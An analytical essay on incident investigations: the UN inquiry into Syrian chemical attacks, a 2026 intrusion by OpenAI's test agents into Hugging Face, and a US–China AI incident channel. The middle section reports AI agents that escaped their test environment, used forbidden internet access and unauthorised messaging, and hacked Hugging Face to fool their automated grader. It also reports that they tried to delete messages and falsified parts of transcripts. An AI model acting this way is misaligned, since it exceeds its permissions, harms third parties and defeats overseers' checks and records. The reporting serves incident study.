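Russia had already tolerated some findings that blamed Syria, so attribution alone did not end the JIM. The United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016) records that in August 2016 the JIM blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks on Talmenes and Sarmin. Although Russia's air force was by then fighting on Syria's side, Russia let the Council renew the mandate later that year. The JIM therefore survived its first crisis, by the test of persistence set out earlier.

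The Khan Shaykhun finding was worse for Moscow than the earlier chlorine findings. Chlorine has everyday industrial uses, but sarin made from Syria's old stockpile implied that the disarmament Churkin had praised was incomplete. The finding also supported the American account of the attack, which the United States had already answered by bombing a Syrian base. Russia cast its first veto before the report appeared, but it could probably guess the result by then. Russia therefore most likely used its veto because of an adverse finding, or because it expected one.

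The renewal rule made it easy to act on that motive. Russia could end the investigation with a single vote against renewal, without expelling anyone or persuading a majority. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed its closure. The Council had already used this kind of rule less than three weeks before it created the JIM, when it approved the nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return.

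Russia probably would not have accepted an open-ended JIM in 2015, given how long the talks took and how much the one-year term protected Russia. Creating the JIM may have required the expiry date that later let Russia close it.

### A team without a veto

Governments that wanted attribution to continue took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by majority, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do this work in place of the JIM.

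By January 2026 the team had issued five reports naming the perpetrators in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe". In its fifth report, issued more than nine years after the attack on Kafr Zeita, the team found that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder there on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom it could name.

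The team's independence left it with poorer access than the JIM had. Syria had given the JIM logbooks, an interview with a pilot and a visit to the airbase while Russia still supported the inquiry. Bashar al-Assad's government gave the new team no such help. When the Kafr Zeita report came out, the OPCW's director-general thanked Syria's new rulers for Damascus's first cooperation with one of the team's investigations, according to Al Wakeel News' *تقرير صادم عما ارتكبه الأسد في حماة عام 2016*.

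### What investigators found after Assad

After Assad fell in December 2024, his successors let inspectors in. The OPCW has kept staff in Syria continuously since November 2025. In May 2026 its experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with equipment and documents. In a statement carried by the state news agency SANA, Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 aerial bombs like those used at al-Lataminah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013. It also reported 18 arrests and visits by inspectors to 32 suspected sites.

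In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to Defence24. In November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. By late that month, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and let investigators interview witnesses, its emergencies minister told OPCW members in a speech reported by Asharq Al-Awsat.

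These discoveries make the JIM's conclusion on Khan Shaykhun more plausible, because they show that Assad's government kept chemical munitions it had not declared, but they do not prove who dropped a bomb there. Syria's new rulers fought Assad and have an interest in blaming him, so it matters that OPCW inspectors saw the munitions themselves. The documents may show who gave the orders, which the JIM never established. The OPCW has settled only seven of the 26 questions it has raised since 2014 about Syria's original declaration.

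## The inquiries into the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

The OPCW's investigators got no help from Syria until Assad had fallen. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened its records much faster in July 2026. It found evidence that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, admitted this publicly the next day, and had outside researchers in its offices eight days after that. But the researchers worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

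An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their closed test environment, exchanged messages without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### How two investigations met

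Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company had shut the intruder out, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff had worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that autonomous agents were responsible, but they did not know whose.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack.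 Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the agents, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that an internal server has been taken over and shuts it down |
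| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside researchers |
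| 26 August | OpenAI and the researchers publish their reports |

The exchange on 20 July was joint fact-finding, though brief and informal. Hugging Face had traces of an unidentified intruder, and OpenAI could not explain credentials its agents held. Once the two companies compared their evidence, they attributed the intrusion in about a day, whereas attribution was the hardest question in most of the historical cases.

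In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave a slightly flattering account of this, saying that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team's discovery came three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI is much franker in its August report, where it concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios made this point its headline in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

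### What Hugging Face contributed

Hugging Face produced the first detailed account of the intrusion, and the only one based mainly on evidence that OpenAI did not hold. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 23-page document, to which OpenAI contributed, covering about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

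Each company could fill gaps in the other's account. Hugging Face had said that the agents reached the internet through a piece of software, which it did not name, and OpenAI named it the following day. The agents had also used a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that Modal itself had not been hacked.

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did, but not their instructions or their reasons. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, inferred that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because every destructive command it sent to the cloud services was a simulation. That is a reasonable inference from conduct, like those the Israel–Lebanon delegates had to make about gunners. OpenAI had better evidence because it had the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

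Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It also meant that the analysis did not depend on a model made by OpenAI, the company that turned out to be responsible.

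### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR had been calling for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believed a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

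*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions that the investigators agreed with OpenAI. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the incident.

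| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Records | Logs from its own systems | Its own systems and agents, plus details from Hugging Face | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the main message board, all supplied by OpenAI |
| People | Its own staff and outside specialists | Its own staff, outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike | Nine OpenAI researchers, interviewed in some depth |
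| Time | Published 11 days after disclosure | Published 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
| Control of the text | Hugging Face, with contributions from OpenAI | OpenAI | The researchers, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

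### Checking for missing evidence

An investigator who depends on the responsible party for records needs a way to tell whether those records are complete. For anyone planning another inquiry, the most useful part of the METR and Redwood report is its description of how they checked this.

On the first visit OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and wrote, and then about 200 more. OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers also had a separate record, the message board on which the agents wrote to each other, so they took 100 messages from it at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of those.

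OpenAI searched harder and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

The researchers had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead and let them describe the gaps. After their 7 August draft reported how large the gaps might be, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were selected by a simple search that the researchers could check. The researchers then drew another 100 messages. This time they matched 93 to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to an agent in the set.

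How much does that prove? Suppose the agents in the new set had really written only 95% of the messages. The chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 would then be

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or about one in 27. The researchers' estimate that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages is therefore fair. (Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they put the share of activity they could actually see at a little over 90%.)

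The sample could not include messages that had disappeared from the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and by then agents had gained administrator control of the system that held the board. The researchers found that agents had tried to delete messages, but found no successful attempts. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. The agents under investigation had therefore been able to tamper with some records of their own conduct, which raised a concern similar to the Syrian investigators' worry about who had handled the bomb fragments.

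### A witness from the same family

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

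They had only six days, so they had little choice about using AI, but they might have had more choice about which model to use. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model would have exposed OpenAI's secrets, but an open model running on OpenAI's own machines, as GLM-5.2 had run on Hugging Face's, could have repeated some of the work. Agreement between two unrelated models would have been stronger evidence than any number of repetitions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

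### Who could cross things out

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let the researchers publish 30.

This is the trade-off between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. The researchers saw unredacted transcripts, which might reveal a good deal about how OpenAI trains its models, while the public saw a filtered account. To compensate, the report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text says so. I think other inquiries should include a similar statement, because it lets investigators warn readers about important omissions without publishing the secret material.

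It works only if the investigators are willing to use it. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A researcher who hopes to be asked back may have a reason to avoid upsetting the company, whereas the admirals in Paris would never have to deal with Rozhestvensky again.

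A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI, not the researchers, for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to require this if companies refuse.

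### Where the accounts differ

The reports agree on the main events. They also match outside evidence from Hugging Face on one point. The company said it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access then.

| Question | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Mainly the internal prototype, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95% and 5% of the agents; a few others are possible |
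| Why attack Hugging Face? | To look up answers, and to get past the marking | Mainly to find out how the marking worked |
| When did the unauthorised messages begin? | May | Outside their scope before 26 June |
| Did OpenAI miss warnings? | Yes, some | Outside their scope |

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. The agents wrongly believed that the automated marking would also check how they had got the answers, so they went looking for a way to fool it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

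OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still describes the search for solutions as "a primary driver", but later says that many agents had found the right answer days earlier and kept attacking because of the grading. OpenAI acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis, so the researchers may have changed its account on this point. Trying to deceive the checker, unlike the ordinary cheating of copying answers, is a bad sign for anyone who relies on automated checks.

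The question OpenAI had added about the test also got a useful answer. The test's designers thought that perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents stuck on such tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in an answer that put some of the blame on the test, but the evidence supports that answer.

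Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. The researchers partly made up for this by reporting that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness in the target.

### Joint inquiry or parallel reports?

The inquiries mostly produced parallel reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face helped each other, but each wrote its own account from its own records. The agreement of 29 July was between OpenAI and the researchers. At the Dogger Bank hearings, by comparison, Britain appointed one of the judges and could cross-examine Russian officers.

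The METR and Redwood investigation is closer to a hosted inspection, like American politicians' 1987 visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar, though these inspectors were much better qualified and had far better access. It makes OpenAI's account of the agents a good deal more credible, but it does not support the company's account of its own conduct, including why the tests continued after the alert of 27 June and why people who had seen the message board in May did not tell those dealing with the takeover in July. OpenAI deserves some credit for raising these questions voluntarily, and said it was still reviewing them, but nobody outside the company has checked the answers as part of this investigation.

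The arrangement survived one small test. In early August, the researchers reported that OpenAI's data covered only a minority of the attack. This gave OpenAI a reason to end the visits, but it responded with more data. OpenAI had less reason to fall out with Hugging Face, since the two companies started on better terms than rival governments usually do. They already did business, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility.

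### Other incidents, and the next one

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the intrusion, but in the Medicare portal case it told the Australian government weeks after learning of the access. Hugging Face was already looking for whoever was responsible and had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent. A duty to notify is most useful in cases where the victim has not noticed the intrusion.

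Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own between July and September, some involving the same outside tester. Pooled findings would have been most valuable here. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies had also set up improvised message boards. No laboratory can establish from its own transcripts whether models from different laboratories do this for the same reason. Yet Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

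Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular, were separate from the one at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the incidents could still have had a common cause, which only a comparison of the records would show.

OpenAI also published its lessons for the whole industry and told the manufacturer about the software flaws its agents had found. Other laboratories can learn from both, but publishing a conclusion does not let a competitor examine the evidence for it.

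METR and Redwood call their investigation an excellent precedent, but it was an ad hoc arrangement for one incident, and they had to negotiate its terms while OpenAI was busy with the emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI have since pledged to host embedded outside evaluators, who would be closer to a standing commission. An evaluator already embedded in late June might have asked why the test was still running. But the pledges will add little if the host company can still decide which questions are in scope, and they do not yet commit either company to sharing evidence with a rival. The Australian inquiry and the American federal and Senate probes have one clear advantage, since government investigators do not need a company's invitation.

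Schneier, a security expert, thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and learned whose agents they were on 20 July. If a foreign laboratory had been responsible, governments might have had to wait those four days, or much longer, without anyone on the other side calling to compare passwords.

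## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. The channel partly answers Schneier's worry about an attack by another country's agents, since each government would know whom to call. But by early December neither had published a definition of an incident, named the people who would take the calls or promised to investigate anything. There is no public record of anyone using the channel.

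### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal AI talks until 2026.

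Asia Society thinks the Geneva channel ended with the change of American president mainly because the generalists who ran it had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them. That can't be the whole explanation, because there was no second meeting in the eight months Biden remained in office after Geneva.

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

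They took about four months. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two teams had discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails for AI.

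Xi was in Washington later that week, and both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two very short, nearly identical texts. Both promise a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government still used "AI". The White House also said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese said "in" November.

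The difference over the name probably matters little for now, but could matter once somebody has to define an incident. An American official might argue that a failure in an ordinary commercial model isn't a "super intelligence" incident.

| Occasion | What the Americans said | What the Chinese said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, with no stated scope |
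| Washington, September 2026 | An SI dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump announced "joint guardrails"; Bessent announced an understanding on military AI | More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control |

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added promises but hardly any text. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told NBC that the two leaders wanted at least minimal guardrails. Asked what that meant, he said they had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece,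 which credits Reuters.

Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and on no autonomy for AI in "major military actions". The first phrase covers much more than the second. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike, and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. The Lima statement was much narrower, but it was clear which decision it covered.

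### The November exchange

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the promised exchange took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told them to ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn. United Daily News later reported that the meeting would be on 27 November and that teams from both sides were settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a photo caption in Abiri's (2026) Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the exchange as due that month.

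By early December neither government had announced that the meeting had taken place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed it. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and since the September texts promised only an "exchange", either government could claim that discussion was the promised exchange.

The state of the channel is just as unclear. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had "agreed to establish". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled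 intrusion or a market crash. Officials have not publicly answered that question or set out a response time or a duty to investigate.

### Why a warning is less than an investigation

The September agreement covers incident notification, in which one party tells another that an incident has occurred. It does not require them to investigate the incident together. Joint analysis would go further, with people from more than one affected or competing party examining evidence of the same incident.

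Suppose that AI agents from an American company break into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that it is a deliberate attack. Then Washington calls to say that a test has gone wrong. An innocent government would probably make that call, say nine times in ten. But a guilty one would probably make it too, say eight times in ten, because the excuse costs nothing. (All these numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance of a deliberate attack is now

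(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28.

So the call has moved Beijing from 30% to 28%.

Specialists from both countries could then examine the agents' records. If an innocent government could produce convincing records nine times in ten, and a guilty one could fake them only one time in ten, convincing records would lower the chance of a deliberate attack to about 4%, with nearly all the reassurance coming from the examination.

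A warning is much stronger evidence of innocence if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely give away its own operation. If a guilty government would call that early one time in ten, and an innocent one would do so six times in ten, the early call alone lowers the probability of guilt from 30% to about 7%.

A government can only report what it knows. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, officials in Washington would have had nothing to report until then, even with a perfect hotline. The missile-launch notices of 1988 don't have this problem, because a government knows when it is about to launch a missile and the other side can track it in flight.

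### Two proposals from one institute

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two plans for doing better. Karson Elmgren, who leads its international strategy work, co-wrote both.

Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* makes provisional recommendations following the May summit. It proposes a voluntary channel for the two governments to share factual, technical information about urgent incidents. The channel would not be used to attribute incidents or share intelligence, and the two sides would address clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working.

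Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think military contacts are more likely to break off when relations worsen. In one version, the State Department would run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with help from the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The arrangement would resemble the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres that pass on missile-launch notices.

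They also define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This would keep trivial failures off the line, but it would probably also exclude the intrusion at Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets and nobody's life was in danger. That seems too strict, since officials might mistake a similar intrusion into a foreign government's systems for espionage. The routine messages could cover some of these cases.

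Excluding hostile acts creates a related problem, because nobody may know in the first hours of an incident whether it is hostile. The parties would have to start using the channel before they could tell whether the incident belonged there. But the exclusion still makes sense, because a government will find it easier to send a warning that isn't also an admission of wrongdoing. Commissions of inquiry are given narrow mandates for a similar reason.

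In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a larger, standing dialogue in which the two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the basis of the US–China naval talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity officials, and the two governments would introduce the whole arrangement in phases.

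| | Published by the two governments | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | None | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | The two sides would write one together |
| Who runs it | Not stated | Civilian agencies | A coordinating group with civilian, military and industry subgroups |
| Duty to notify | None | None; voluntary | The two sides would set procedures |
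| After an alert | Not stated | Technical information only | Consultation and review |

The proposals overlap a good deal, and Elmgren and Koh's smaller one could grow into the larger, since they want to be able to widen its scope later. The proposals differ on whether to involve the armed forces and on what should happen after a warning. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel away from military institutions, while Godek and Elmgren want military cyber officials in the dialogue and would use existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. Disputes over Taiwan should be less likely to disrupt the civilian version. But if an AI system run by one country's armed forces malfunctioned, a civilian regulator might be the last to hear about it.

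A review after an AI incident would also be hard to separate from attribution. Naval officers reviewing an incident at sea usually know whose ships were involved, but people reviewing an AI incident might first have to establish whose model it was and who had been running it.

Godek and Elmgren's plan comes closer to joint fact-finding than the other, but the naval agreement they use as a model gives neither side a right to a joint investigation, as the Hainan collision showed. If the AI dialogue also lacked that right, the reviews could consist of each side presenting its own version of events.

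### Who would answer the phone

So far neither government has housed the dialogue where Elmgren and Koh suggested. Bessent's Treasury leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of his trade talks. Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the other agencies that want to take part. China's chair in September was He Lifeng, who also handles trade, and Mao Ning's reply in October suggests that the foreign ministry is not in charge.

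Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the ability to test models and the power to make decisions belong to different people. CAISI has the American government's largest pool of testing expertise, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. In China, several agencies have some claim to jurisdiction, but none has clear authority to evaluate advanced models.

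This would matter a great deal for a joint review, where each side needs someone who can understand the other's evidence and has permission to discuss it. A duty officer could pass on a simple warning, so it would matter less there.

### What Chinese scholars propose

The Chinese government has said very little about what it wants from the channel. Several Chinese scholars have been specific, but their views are not official policy.

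Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warned before the May summit that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She suggested narrow cooperation, including communication about incidents and joint or parallel exercises simulating an emergency. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also proposed that, as a first step, the relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could develop into something more formal. She also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and venues, perhaps in third countries, where experts can examine difficult questions together without risking their careers or future travel.

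Xiao cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that such cooperation helps, saying a Chinese model helped contain the agents. That is a bit generous, because Hugging Face ran the model, GLM-5.2, itself to analyse the attack. The case is better evidence for the value of a model that anyone can download than for the value of cooperation between governments.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao would start from the Lima statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that he wants Britain, France and Russia to join the statement's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China to work out detailed rules for assessing the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on red lines. He also wants them to assess dangers such as losing control of AI agents.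 Most of his plan aims to prevent incidents, but it would also give investigators agreed standards to apply if one occurred.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning, but insists on reciprocity. She says China would not accept being fitted into frameworks that the United States alone defined.

These ideas are closer to the American ones than one might expect given the mistrust between the governments. Xiao's contact points are a modest version of Elmgren and Koh's channel, and her working group could do some of what Godek and Elmgren have in mind. But no Chinese scholar in this group has publicly offered American investigators access to a Chinese laboratory, and neither institute proposal includes access to American laboratories for Chinese investigators.

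### Calls that nobody answered

The strongest reason to doubt the channel is that China has failed to answer calls before. Elmgren and Koh recount that China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision. China also left the two countries' Defense Telephone Link dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, although it had not formally suspended the link. Calls on that link also need 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow for AI agents that can break into a company in an afternoon.

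An unanswered hotline call can cause a false alarm, because the caller can't tell whether the other side is hiding something, is angry, or hasn't decided what to say.

The usual reply is that narrow, routine contact between the two countries resumes after interruptions. Naval talks resumed in 2024 after a twenty-month break. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait met the American commander in the Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Godek and Elmgren draw on this sort of record to argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain regular, narrow talks if both find them useful.

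The reply is fair for a standing dialogue, because a delayed review can still teach the participants something. It doesn't help a hotline much, because a warning about AI agents inside a power grid is useless if the other side won't take calls for another twenty months. The evidence that contact resumes after ruptures therefore supports Godek and Elmgren's reviews much better than it supports Elmgren and Koh's channel.

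Elmgren and Koh have a partial answer. They want notifications to reach technical staff without first going up the political chain, and a technician with a standard form might well respond when a minister would not. But China made the defence link unusable in 2022 as part of a wider display of anger, and it could tell its technicians to stop answering too.

### Chips, copying and the trade talks

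The new dialogue also has to survive a bitter contest over the technology. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, American officials and companies argued about whether Chinese firms had copied American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Xiao recalls that Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, then raised possible sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

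The two governments could have analyzed each of these accusations jointly. Specialists can test a model for a backdoor and look for signs of distillation, although proof would probably require records that neither company wants to hand over. Instead, the governments made the accusations publicly, and nothing in the September texts suggests that the channel would cover either one.

Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips only days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. The summit still went ahead, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes it as remarkably warm, with a hug at the airport. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in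 the American lead over China makes him freer to approve talks on AI. This suggests that a dispute over chips does not necessarily end talks between the two countries.

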